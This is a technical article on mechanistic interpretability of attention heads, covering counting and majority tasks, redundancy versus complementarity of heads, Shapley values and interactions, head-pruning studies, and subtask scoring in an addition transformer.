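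The heads in the 16-head model have two dimensions, which makes the condition much easier to meet. If the three value vectors don't all lie on one line, the line through $v_2$ and $T$ has $v_0$ on one side and $v_1$ on the other, and it satisfies the conditions on all three digits for any $w_{01}$ and $w_{02}$. This is because extra 2s move the output straight towards $v_2$ without changing its direction from $v_2$, which depends only on the ratio of 1s to 0s. So if the start token and the "=" get negligible attention, a perfect separator exists (on strings of limited length, a tiny shift of the line puts the ties on the right side).

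If the attention is lopsided, the directions for different strings lie close together and are hard to tell apart. This would explain why head 3, with a $w_{01}$ of 6.3, does so much better than head 2, with a $w_{01}$ of 70. Head 13, in the same run, has a $w_{02}$ of 0.62, about the same as heads 2 and 3, but its $w_{01}$ is 838 and its separation accuracy is 0.64.

The ratios of successful heads are therefore not required, but they make the task easier. Equal attention to 0s and 1s gives the widest spacing, and ignoring the 2s preserves it. On a string with 350 counted digits and a hundred 2s, the spacing shrinks to 78% of its full size when $w_{02}$ is 1, but only to 97% when it is 10. If training favours wide spacing for this reason, it doesn't do so in every head, because around 40% of the heads fail, many of them with attention so lopsided that hardly any spacing remains.

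### What other models learn on majority tasks

The gap around a tie also appears in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis of MAJORITY, which is the same problem without the 2s. The paper studies how much of the space of possible weights solves the task exactly. For a model with one head, it reduces the problem to a sequence with one value for each possible number of 1s. The decision boundary has to fall between the values for the two central counts, where the right answer changes. A smaller gap between those values leaves a narrower range of biases that can solve the task.

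*What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* (Elimadi, 2026) trains very small models on this task and compares them with a hand-built solution that Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith published in 2022. The models have one head and one-number embeddings, like Fraknói's construction, but every position attends to the whole string, and the model averages all the outputs before classifying the string. In the hand-built solution, all queries and keys are zero, so every digit gets the same weight.

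None of the ten training runs with ordinary softmax attention and odd-length strings ended up there. In all ten, each digit attends more to digits of the same value. The two attention scores differ by about 1.10, so a matching digit gets three times as much weight as a non-matching one. Models trained this way on strings of 11 digits got every test string of 301 digits right.

Elimadi doesn't explain why the difference is 1.10, but the spacing of outputs may be the reason. Let $k$ be the weight on a digit of the same kind divided by the weight on a digit of the other kind, and let $u = (k - 1)/(k + 1)$. Near a tie, an extra 1 moves the averaged output $1 + u - u^2$ times as far as it would with equal attention. This factor is largest when $u = 1/2$, where $k = 3$ and the difference in scores is $\ln 3$, or 1.099. The spacing is then 25% wider than in the hand-built solution. In the 16-head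 counting model, only the "=" position supplies the answer, so this gain isn't available, and equal attention to 0s and 1s is best. Both the successful counting heads and Elimadi's models therefore have roughly the ratio that keeps close cases furthest apart. This suggests that spacing may explain the ratios, but nobody has tested whether it does.

A good attention pattern isn't enough if the threshold is slightly off. Elimadi trained the same kind of model on strings of even length, about 22% of which were ties labelled as "no majority of 1s". Accuracy on strings of 100 digits was 71%, compared with 96% after training on strings of odd length. Removing the ties brought it back to 96%. Elimadi's explanation is that ties keep the attention pattern from forming.

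A misplaced threshold would produce almost the same accuracy. If the training strings have 12 digits, the model only needs a threshold between six 1s and seven. A model that puts it halfway, at a share of about 54%, would get every 100-digit string wrong in which 51 to 54 digits are 1s. These make up about 28% of random strings, so accuracy would be about 72%. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell further, to 55%, when 30% of the training strings were ties. The noisy majority task is less exposed to this problem. Only about 1% of its training strings are ties, and many of the strings are long enough to leave little room for a misplaced threshold.

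### When the task is to report a number

In the histogram task, a model must report, for each letter in a string, how often it occurs, so that A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, studied models with one head followed by a feed-forward block, mostly on strings of 10 letters from an alphabet of 32. They describe two strategies that divide the work differently between the head and the feed-forward block.

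In relation-based counting, the head compares letters. In the simplest hand-built version, which has no softmax, each letter gives an attention value of 1 to every copy of itself and 0 to other letters. The sum of these values is the count, which a single neuron in the feed-forward block can extract. This doesn't work with softmax, because the weights add up to 1 no matter how many copies there are. A start token solves the problem. It is always present and doesn't have to be counted, so its share of the attention can change with the number of copies.

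Behrens and colleagues found a trained model that works roughly like this and gets 99.9% of its answers right. But its head attends less to copies of the same letter than to other letters, the reverse of the hand-built version without softmax. This can work because, under softmax, each copy that replaces another letter among the 10 leaves more weight for the start token. Someone who expected a counting head to attend to the things it counts would probably dismiss this one.

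In inventory-based counting, the head only has to mix the letters. The feed-forward block then measures how much of each letter is in the mixture, using at least one neuron per letter of the alphabet. Trained models with softmax but no start token came close to perfect accuracy only when they had enough neurons for this. One model solved the task perfectly with attention weights that don't depend on the letters at all. A head can therefore be very simple if the rest of the model is large enough. When a model has the capacity for both strategies, Behrens and colleagues couldn't tell which one it uses or whether it combines them.

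The same architecture can learn different attention patterns for this task. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) reports two ways that trained models can solve it. In one, the attention weights depend almost entirely on position, and each position attends mainly to itself. In the other, letters attend more to copies of themselves.

### When the task is to detect a symbol

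Some other tasks need the collapse that ruins head 1. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a one-head model that must detect whether a string contains a particular symbol. One occurrence should count as much as fifty, so the output shouldn't reflect proportions. The ideal head gives the target symbol so much more weight than the others that a single occurrence dominates the output. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the paper's result guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 if the target gets 20,000 times as much weight as any other symbol.

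They also proved that for any fixed attention pattern in a one-head model, there is some target symbol in this task that the model can't learn to detect reliably, however well one trains its output weights. In the noisy majority task, by contrast, a suitable classifier can compensate for a wide range of attention patterns.

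## Do the heads of the counting model duplicate or complement one another?

Zsámboki and colleagues asked whether the 16 heads of the counting model all solve the same subtask, which they call a pseudo-ensemble, or solve different subtasks and need one another to solve the whole problem. An ordinary ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained models by voting or averaging. The counting heads could be at most a pseudo-ensemble, because they learn together and the output layer adds up their contributions.

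Two heads are redundant if they carry the same useful information, so removing one would barely reduce the model's performance. They are complementary if together they achieve what neither achieves alone. A pseudo-ensemble should consist mostly of redundant heads, while a division of labour requires complementary ones.

### What pairs of heads achieve

Zsámboki and colleagues give two examples of how the heads could divide the work. One head could count the 0s and another the 1s, with the output layer comparing the counts, or each head could specialise in strings with a certain number of 2s. Either way, a pair of heads should have a much higher separation accuracy than either head alone. In a pseudo-ensemble, where one head is already enough to produce the answer, adding a second should raise the accuracy only a little.

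The paper and Fraknói's thesis each print the scores of all pairs for three training runs. Here are some of them:

| Run | Heads | Separation accuracy alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, first | 0 and 9 | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Paper, first | 5 and 13 | 0.99 and 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Paper, first | 2 and 4 | 0.53 and 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Paper, third | 11 and 12 | 0.96 and 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Thesis, first | 9 and 10 | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
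| Thesis, third | 2 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.98 |

Successful heads rarely gain much from a partner, as the pseudo-ensemble predicts, but they also have little room to improve. A head that scores 0.98 can gain only 0.02, which is about the share of ties in the test set, so even a perfect pair may differ from its better head only in handling ties. We therefore can't tell from the pair scores whether two successful heads also complement each other.

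Two failed heads usually perform poorly together too. Across the six runs, the heads that score 0.54 or less form 129 pairs with one another. One of these pairs reaches 0.98, 14 score between 0.61 and 0.86, and the rest stay below 0.60. Zsámboki and colleagues say that such pairs still perform poorly, while Fraknói says that two bad heads can sometimes do well together. Each is right about their own runs, since the one pair that succeeds comes from Fraknói's thesis.

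A failed head can also help a successful one. In the paper's third run, head 12 scores only 0.53, but it raises the scores of eight of the nine heads that are above 0.90 on their own, five of them to 1.00. This may be because its output reflects the number of 2s, which would let the classifier correct for the small amount of attention the other heads still give to 2s. The paper doesn't give this head's attention ratios, so we can't check.

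Groups of three or four heads can score nearly perfectly even if their heads don't complement one another. If eight of the 16 heads succeed on their own, a random group of four contains at least one of them 96% of the time. But some groups do depend on a combination of heads. Fraknói found triplets that reach perfect accuracy even though every pair of heads within them scores much lower.

### How two failed heads can succeed together

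A head can't literally count 0s, but it can measure them against the 2s. Suppose head C gives equal weight to 0s and 2s and none to 1s, and has a value of 1 for a 0 and a value of 0 for a 2. Head D does the same with 1s instead of 0s. If we leave out the start token and the "=", their outputs are

$$O_C = \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_2}, \qquad O_D = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

As long as the string contains at least one 2, $O_D$ is larger than $O_C$ exactly when there are more 1s than 0s, so a linear classifier can get the right answer by subtracting one output from the other. Each head is almost useless alone, because its output depends mainly on the number of 2s. We estimate that the best threshold on $O_C$ classifies only about 54% of the test strings correctly.

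Some heads in the paper's first run may complement one another in this way. Among the digits, heads 2 and 13 attend almost only to 0s and 2s, while heads 4 and 7 give the 0s almost no weight. The four mixed pairs, with one head from each group, score between 0.78 and 0.86, while heads 2 and 13 together score only 0.56 and heads 4 and 7 score 0.49. These scores would be expected if heads 4 and 7 split their attention between 1s and 2s, but the paper rounds its ratios too coarsely to confirm it. If the two heads in a pair weigh the 2s differently, the boundary between the answers is curved and a linear classifier will miss some strings, which could be why the mixed pairs score below 0.98.

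Such a pair comes close to the first division of labour that Zsámboki and colleagues describe. The heads can divide the work, but in most runs such pairs can add little to what the successful heads already do.

### Does the model behave like the average of its heads?

For an ensemble, one should be able to predict the accuracy of the whole model from the accuracies of its heads. Zsámboki and colleagues tested this with a weighted average. The weight of head $h$ is

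$$\alpha_h = \frac{\lVert w_{h,5} - w_{h,4} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert w_{k,5} - w_{k,4} \rVert}$$

where the numerator is the length of the difference between the head's output weights for "5" and "4". A head for which this difference is twice as long counts twice as much. The weights sum to 1, and multiplying each by the head's separation accuracy and adding up the products gives the weighted average.

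They computed this average and the model's own accuracy in four training runs, at checkpoints between the 10th and the 100th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The correlation between the two was 0.72. They take this as a sign that the model works as an ensemble, in which training makes the heads as good as possible and also finds a good way to combine them.

But checkpoints from the same run aren't independent. If the heads and the model both improve over an epoch, the next checkpoint will show both improvements again. Any two quantities that rise during training will therefore correlate, even if neither depends on the other. The many dots in the plot come from only four separate training runs. A correlation of 0.72 also means a straight line accounts for only about half of the variation in model accuracy ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$).

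The weights are also a poor measure of what each head contributes. Their lengths don't reflect how much a head's output varies from string to string, so a head whose output has collapsed into a single point can get a large weight even though it adds only a constant. The output weights barely change during training, so nearly all the change in the average comes from the heads' separation accuracies. Zsámboki and colleagues don't compare their average with an unweighted one, which would show whether the weights matter.

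Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the heads are redundant, because a model's accuracy can rise with the average quality of its heads while a few complementary pairs also contribute. The correlation is evidence against an extreme division of labour in which every head scores about 50% alone, but the single-head scores already rule that out. Comparing fully trained models from many separate runs would avoid the problem of dependent checkpoints, but nearly all of these models are close to perfect, so there would be little variation in accuracy to predict.

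Zsámboki and colleagues also looked for cooperation during training. They trained 300 models with a single head and 100 models with 64 heads, all with two-number embeddings and one-number head outputs. Of the heads trained alone, 9.7% succeeded and 1.7% were perfect, compared with 2.0% and 0.2% of the heads trained together. They concluded that heads don't benefit from being trained together. But a head trained alone must solve the whole task to reduce the model's errors, while one of 64 heads doesn't have to. We would therefore expect lower individual scores both from a pseudo-ensemble with many spare heads and from a division of labour.

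### Shapley values and interactions

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide the score of a group among its members. Imagine adding the heads to the model one at a time. Each head changes the score by some amount, which depends on the heads that are already there. The Shapley value of a head is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[ v(P_h^\pi \cup \{h\}) - v(P_h^\pi) \bigr]$$

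Here $n$ is the number of heads, $\pi$ runs over all the orders, $P_h^\pi$ is the set of heads that come before $h$, and $v$ is the score of a set. As *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes, this is the only way to divide the score that has four properties: the values add up to the score of the full set of heads, heads with identical effects get the same value, a head that never changes the score gets zero, and when two scores are added, each head's value is the sum of its values under the two scores.

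Neither the thesis nor the paper reports Shapley values for its pairs, so we calculate them below from the printed scores, treating each pair as if it were the whole model. Without any heads, a classifier can only guess, so we subtract 0.50 from each separation accuracy to give the empty set a score of zero.

| | Complementary pair (thesis, third run, heads 2 and 4) | Redundant pair (thesis, first run, heads 9 and 10) |
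|---|---|---|
| First head alone | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.00 | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 |
| Second head alone | 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01 | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 |
| Both heads | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 |
| Shapley values | 0.235 and 0.245 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
| Interaction | +0.47 | −0.48 |

Two heads can be added in only two orders. Head 2 adds nothing if it comes first. If it comes after head 4, it raises the score from 0.01 to 0.48, a gain of 0.47, so its average gain is 0.235. In the redundant pair, whichever head comes first adds 0.48 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.24.

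The Shapley values are almost the same in both pairs, even though losing one head would ruin the complementary pair and have no effect on the redundant pair. In each pair, the two values must add up to 0.48 and the heads are nearly interchangeable, so each head gets about half.

The interaction term does distinguish between the two cases:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second})$$

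The interaction between two heads is positive when they score higher together than the sum of their separate scores, and negative when they score lower. Each head's Shapley value is its score alone plus half of the interaction. The complementary heads get almost all of their Shapley value from the interaction. For the redundant heads, the interaction is negative and reduces each head's Shapley value to half of its score alone.

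If we didn't subtract the 0.50, the interaction of the complementary pair would be 0.98 − 0.50 − 0.51 = −0.03, and the pair would look slightly redundant.

The sign of the interaction also depends on how we score the heads. Heads A and B from the earlier example carry the same signal but have opposite constants. By separation accuracy, each head scores 1.00 alone and the pair scores 1.00 together, so the interaction is −0.50. By learned accuracy, each scores 0.50 alone and the pair scores 1.00, so the interaction is +0.50. The heads are redundant in the information their outputs contain, but complementary in the accuracy the model reaches when all other heads are set to zero. In one of Fraknói's runs, heads 9 and 13 have learned accuracies of 0.58 and 0.51 alone but reach 0.98 together. They might each handle part of the task, or their constants might cancel out.

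### The other heads matter too

In the full model, the interaction between two heads can change with the set $S$ of other heads that are present. The general form is

$$I(S) = v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The third thesis run also has six heads that each score at least 0.99 alone. Once one of them is present, heads 2 and 4 add almost nothing, so their interaction falls to about zero.

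To estimate the heads' Shapley values, suppose a set of heads in the 16-head model scores 0.48 if it contains any of the six successful heads or both heads 2 and 4, and zero otherwise. This simplification ignores the weaker combinations that head 2 forms with other failed heads. If heads are added one at a time, head 2 raises the score only when head 4 is already present and none of the six successful heads are, which happens in one order out of 56. Its Shapley value is therefore about 0.009, compared with 0.077 for each successful head. Under this simplification, Shapley values distinguish the complementary pair from the successful heads. But six heads that each contributed a separate 0.077 would get the same values, so the Shapley values don't show that the successful heads are redundant.

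Sixteen heads can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, but calculating their exact Shapley values requires only the scores of 65,536 sets of heads, because many orders lead to the same set. Fraknói still found this too slow and used Shapley values only in smaller models, to choose which heads to keep. Zsámboki and colleagues measured separation accuracy for all groups of heads, so they could have computed every Shapley value and interaction, but they report neither.

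### Measuring credit and interaction in language models

The number of sets doubles with every additional head. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, studied XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 heads, for which an exact calculation would require $2^{144}$ evaluations, a number with 44 digits. They measured accuracy on 512 examples and subtracted the accuracy with all heads removed, much as we subtracted 0.50. They sampled random orders instead of trying every one. Because they were looking for harmful heads, they also stopped sampling a head once they were fairly confident that its value was positive. Even so, the method took several days on one graphics processor, and about 100 times as much computation as a simpler score based on gradients.

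One of their shortcuts was to ignore the part of each order in which fewer than half of the heads remain, so a head's value mostly reflects what it adds when most of the others are present. If the two thesis pairs were part of a large model and the other heads had no effect, each head's partner would be present about three quarters of the time. The complementary heads would then get about 0.35 and 0.36, and the redundant heads only 0.12 each. The shortcut therefore helps to distinguish complementary heads from redundant ones, but the values no longer add up to the group's score. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same sampling methods to study which heads matter for particular features of grammar.

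A Shapley value also depends on the score it divides. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the players are heads whose measurements feed a separate classifier that predicts whether the language model's answer is right. A high value means that the classifier relies on the head. Like separation accuracy, it is weak evidence of how useful the head is to the language model. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) considers only single heads and pairs, and gives each head its individual score plus half of its interactions with the others. It calculates both from the entropy of the heads' attention, which is roughly how much the most attended positions vary across inputs. A head could score well on this measure without helping the model answer.

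Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured interactions directly in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They studied ten heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it must choose between two names. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the answer is "Mary". Their score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and they replace each removed head's output with an average. Scoring all 1,024 sets of heads took about 21 minutes on one processor. At the same speed, scoring all the sets of the 26 heads in their larger analysis would take more than two and a half years.

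For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues compute $I(S)$ for all 256 sets of the other eight heads. They call the largest positive value synergy and the size of the most negative value redundancy, so a pair can have both. One pair has a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy. Others switch between synergy and redundancy depending on which other heads are present. The three pairs formed by the "name movers", heads known for copying the missing name into the answer, have an average synergy of 0.27 and an average redundancy of 0.17. In a caption, Aghilar and colleagues call pairs of heads with the same role "redundancy-dominated", but in their tables these pairs have more synergy than redundancy.

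They also proved that a single number per pair can miss cooperation among three components. Their example is a task whose answer depends on whether the number of 1s among three random bits is odd. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help predict the answer unless the third is also known. If three heads each carried one of the bits, every pair would have an interaction of zero when the third head was absent. Fraknói's triplets may be a milder version of this.

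*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gives every pair of heads a synergy score and a redundancy score, then averages the difference over all of a head's partners. This average makes the heads easy to rank but hides which partner a head needs. Head 2 in the third thesis run would look unremarkable if we averaged its one excellent partnership with many poor ones. *ProxySPEX* (2025) keeps the interactions separate. It zeroes different groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and estimates the interactions from the effect on accuracy. It found that interactions account for more of that effect in deeper layers, especially those between heads in the same layer.

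## Does scoring heads help to choose which ones to keep?

Pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller or faster, is a practical test of any score for heads. If the score identifies good heads, the model should still work without the low-scoring ones, and it should work better than it would without the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The outcome of removing heads depends on whether training continues afterward. If it doesn't, the output weights stay as they were, and the model loses any constants that the removed heads supplied. If training continues, the output layer can adjust, and the information in the remaining heads matters more.

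### Halving heads

One head is enough to solve the noisy majority task, but models that start with a single head rarely learn to do it perfectly. Fraknói therefore started with many heads and removed them during training, a method the thesis calls "halving heads":

1. Train the model until its validation accuracy is above 95%.
2. Score the remaining heads and set the outputs of the worse half to zero for good.
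3. Continue training until validation accuracy is above 95% again, then make the next cut. Stop cutting when one head is left.

A model with 16 heads needs four cuts. In most runs, accuracy either dipped a little at each cut and soon recovered, or fell sharply after the fourth cut and then recovered. In a few runs, it never fully recovered.

Fraknói scored each head by its own separation accuracy and, separately, by its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the separation accuracy of a group of heads. As a baseline, Fraknói trained a model with a large embedding and all heads but one masked from the beginning. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that reached 100% test accuracy.

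| Method | 4 heads, embedding size 8 | 16 heads, embedding size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 9 | 34 |
| One head from the beginning, others masked | 7 | 26 |
| Halving by separation accuracy | 13 | 35 |
| Halving by Shapley value | 19 | not run |

An ordinary one-head model with embedding size 2 was perfect in 2 runs out of 100. Much of the improvement over this model comes from the larger embedding, because masking alone raises the number of perfect runs to 7 or 26. Zsámboki and colleagues found the same effect without pruning. In their single-head models, where the head output is one number, the share of perfect heads rose from 1.7% at embedding size 2 to 17% at size 32.

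The thesis calls the difference between 19 and 9 significant, but it is borderline. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% to 7% of the time, depending on the test. The gap between 19 and 7 is more convincing, since it would occur by chance about 2% of the time by an exact test. The gaps between separation accuracy and masking, 13 against 7 and 35 against 26, could easily be due to chance.

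Fraknói also tried halving with randomly chosen heads and found this worked about as well as masking from the beginning, though the thesis doesn't report the numbers. So starting with many heads doesn't seem to help by itself. If halving helps, it is probably because of which heads are kept.

It is less clear that choosing heads by Shapley value works better than choosing them by separation accuracy. When two heads are left, Shapley values split their interaction equally, so the head with the higher separation accuracy also has the higher Shapley value. If the values are recalculated after each cut, the two methods can disagree only about the first cut, from four heads to two. A gap of 19 to 13 would occur by chance at least a quarter of the time.

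Unpruned models win if the standard is 98% accuracy instead of 100%. All 100 of the unpruned 16-head models and 72 of the unpruned 4-head models passed this threshold, more than with any pruning method. Halving produced at least as many perfect models, but also more models that fell below 98%. (Fraknói counted a run as a failure if it ended with more than one head, which makes halving look slightly worse.)

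### When heads become good

A score is useful for pruning only if good heads stay good. Zsámboki and colleagues tracked the separation accuracy of all 16 heads during training. At first the scores vary widely, with some already very high, and very bad heads can become very good or the reverse. After around 50 epochs the scores start to settle, and nearly all heads end up either very good or very bad. Pruning in the early epochs could therefore remove a head that would have become good. Masking all but one head from the beginning is the extreme case, because it picks a head before any training.

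How a head turns out also depends on how many others are trained with it. At embedding size 2, Zsámboki and colleagues got perfect heads more often when they trained heads alone (about 5 of 300) than when they trained them in groups of 64 (13 of 6,400). The counts are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At embedding size 1, neither group produced a perfect head.

Fraknói compared 100 one-head models with 100 models that had 64 heads, all at embedding size 2. The 64-head models reached high accuracy about twice as often, even though their heads were worse on average. A model with 64 heads has 64 chances to get a good one. In the experiments of Zsámboki and colleagues, 2.0% of the heads trained together were successful. If these were spread randomly over the models, about 73% of the 64-head models would contain at least one. Only 9.7% of the one-head models had a successful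 head.

Good heads help only if the rest of the model can use their outputs. In Fraknói's 64-head models, the outputs of all the heads are reduced to just two numbers before they reach the output layer, which may be why the advantage was only twofold.

### Pruning translation models

Head pruning became a research topic in 2019, with two studies of machine translation. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Both have attention heads, and the decoder has extra heads that attend to the encoder's output.

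Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a trained English-to-French model without retraining it. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The full model scored 36.05. When they removed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time, only eight removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. Most layers needed only one head. The exception was the last layer of heads that read from the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

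This doesn't mean that 88 of the 96 heads are useless, because some may be redundant with one another. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively from the whole model. Performance noticeably declined only after they had removed about 20% of the heads from the translation model, or about 40% from BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing more heads made performance drop sharply.

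They chose the order of removal with a score based on gradients:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,O_h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial O_h}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The score estimates how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the strength of the head's output. Ranking heads by this score gave better results than ranking them by the effect of removing each one separately. This may be because most of those effects were too small to distinguish from noise, so the order of most heads was close to random.

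The gradient score doesn't distinguish between a head's signal and its constant. Take heads A and B from the earlier example, which contribute $-2+s$ and $+2+s$ to the difference between the two logits, and add a head C that contributes only $s$. All three carry the same information, but A's contribution has an average size of 2 and C's has an average size of 1, so A gets twice the score. This ranking is right if the model won't be retrained. Without C, the model still gets every answer right, but without A, half of the strings fall on the decision boundary. If training continues, the output layer can replace the missing constant, so there is no reason to prefer A.

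The second study, by Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, made pruning part of training. They started from a trained model, multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

The gates are random during training, and $P(g_h \neq 0)$ is the probability that a gate is at least partly open. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates.

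In an English-to-Russian model, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, four encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. When they pruned all three types of heads, they could remove more than half while losing at most 0.25 BLEU, far more than the 20% that Michel and colleagues could remove. This is probably in large part because the other heads could adapt. The heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word, remained longest. But some of them also developed new functions as other heads were removed, so a head's usefulness after pruning depends only partly on what it did before.

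Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. With 26 heads, the pruned model scored 28.90 and the model trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the full model with 144 heads. They didn't compare their method with removing random heads, so we can't tell how much of the pruned model's advantage came from choosing which heads to keep.

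Heads in translation models don't seem to differ much in importance early in training, whereas the separation accuracies of the counting heads vary widely from the start. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at different stages of training a smaller German-to-English model. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads they removed. From the tenth epoch onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score.

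### Which scores choose well?

Any ranking describes the model before pruning. Removing a head can make a low-ranked head essential if the two did the same job. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) therefore recalculates its gradient-based scores after each removal.

A low score can also mean that a head does nothing or that it does harm. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) separates these cases by fitting gates like those of Voita and colleagues under two penalties, one favouring open gates and the other closed. A head is helpful if its gate stays open under both penalties, harmful if it stays closed under both, and irrelevant to the task if the gate follows the penalty.

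Different scores can select very different heads. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) reports that the gradient score of Michel and colleagues mostly removes heads from the lower layers, and that adding a term for the spread of each head's attention distributes the cuts over all layers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues instead that heads in the higher layers are usually less important, because the representations of different tokens become so similar there that attention can no longer distinguish them.

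Scores based only on attention also have problems. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables, describes two heads in the first layer with equally concentrated attention, only one of which has a large effect when removed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) prunes heads that give much of their attention to the start token. Their average attention to this token falls as the text gets longer because the attention is spread over more tokens, so a fixed cutoff would classify some heads differently on long texts than on short ones.

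*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) measured how well a head's "routing score" predicts the effect of changing that head, which takes more compute to measure. For each of nine tasks, it took the ten heads with the highest routing scores and checked whether they were among the 100 heads, out of 1,024, that affected the loss most when replaced by an average. Of the 90 selections, 31 were among those 100 heads in one version of the model and 46 in the other, compared with about nine expected from random selection. The routing score is therefore informative, but about half or more of the selections were outside the top 100.

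Even measured effects may not carry over to another version of the same model. In that study, the ten most important heads for a task were almost completely different in the two versions. By contrast, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the same six heads were the most important in five training runs of a 16-head model that classifies particle collisions. This is surprising if each run started from independent random weights, because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so their numbers are arbitrary.

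How many heads can be pruned from a model depends on the task as well as the score. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that a simplified theoretical model has to keep about one head for each hidden feature in the data. The noisy majority task needs only one quantity, the balance of 0s and 1s, which fits Fraknói's success in pruning down to a single head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) adds that head size matters too, since splitting the same capacity over several heads reduces interference but leaves each head less able to represent complex relations.

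Random removal is a strong baseline when few heads are removed. In GPT-2, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* found that random pruning sometimes gave better results than its score when 12% of the heads or fewer were removed. A fair test therefore needs deeper cuts and several random orders. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes heads cumulatively according to five different rankings and compares them with five random orders. But the random orders don't remove the same number of heads from each layer as the rankings do, so a ranking could stand out merely because it removes more heads from a sensitive layer.

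## How should a head be judged when the heads have different jobs?

A single head can solve the noisy majority task, so it makes sense to score each counting head on the whole task. Other tasks have several parts, and different heads may do different parts. To add two five-digit numbers, for example, a model has to add the two digits in each column and also carry ones to the left. Suppose a head adds the digits in every column perfectly, but nothing in the model handles carries. The model then gets a question right only if no column produces a carry. Two random digits add up to less than 10 in 55 cases out of 100, so the model gets only $0.55^5$, or about 5%, of questions right, and accuracy on whole questions would make the head look almost useless even though it does its own job perfectly.

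Subtask accuracy, which measures how well a head does its own part, is a fairer score. It requires specifying the value the head should supply and the inputs on which that value changes the answer. One can then remove the head and check whether the model gets worse only on those inputs.

### Addition with three heads

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. It has three heads and a feed-forward block. They broke the task down into three simple functions of the two digits in a column:

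- The digit sum is the sum without its carry, so 8 and 5 give 3.
- The carry function shows whether the digits add up to 10 or more.
- The sum-of-nine function shows whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case a carry that arrives from the right continues to the left.

The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carries before it reaches the columns they come from. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the three heads attend to three neighbouring columns. Head 3 supplies the digit sum of the column itself. Head 2 supplies the carry from the next column to the right and whether its digits sum to nine, and head 1 supplies the carry from the column after that.

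When the model computes the hundreds digit of 00468 + 00335, head 3 supplies 4 + 3 = 7, head 2 indicates that the tens add up to nine, and head 1 indicates that the units produce a carry. The carry passes through the tens, so the digit is 8. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward block stores the right answer for each of the 60 possible combinations (ten digit sums, three states from head 2 and two from head 1), but they haven't confirmed this step experimentally.

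To test the roles, they replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss on questions that need only digit sums. The loss rose from 0.05 to 0.08 without head 1 or head 2, but to 3.7 without head 3. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, guessing at random among ten digits would give 2.3, so without head 3 the model often gives a wrong digit a high probability.

When Quirke and Barez removed the heads without singling out a subtask, removing head 1 had little effect on this kind of digit. Head 1's carry matters only if its column produces a carry and the column next to it adds up to nine, which happens in 0.45 × 0.10, or 4.5%, of random questions. An average over all questions therefore gives head 1 a low score even if it does its subtask perfectly.

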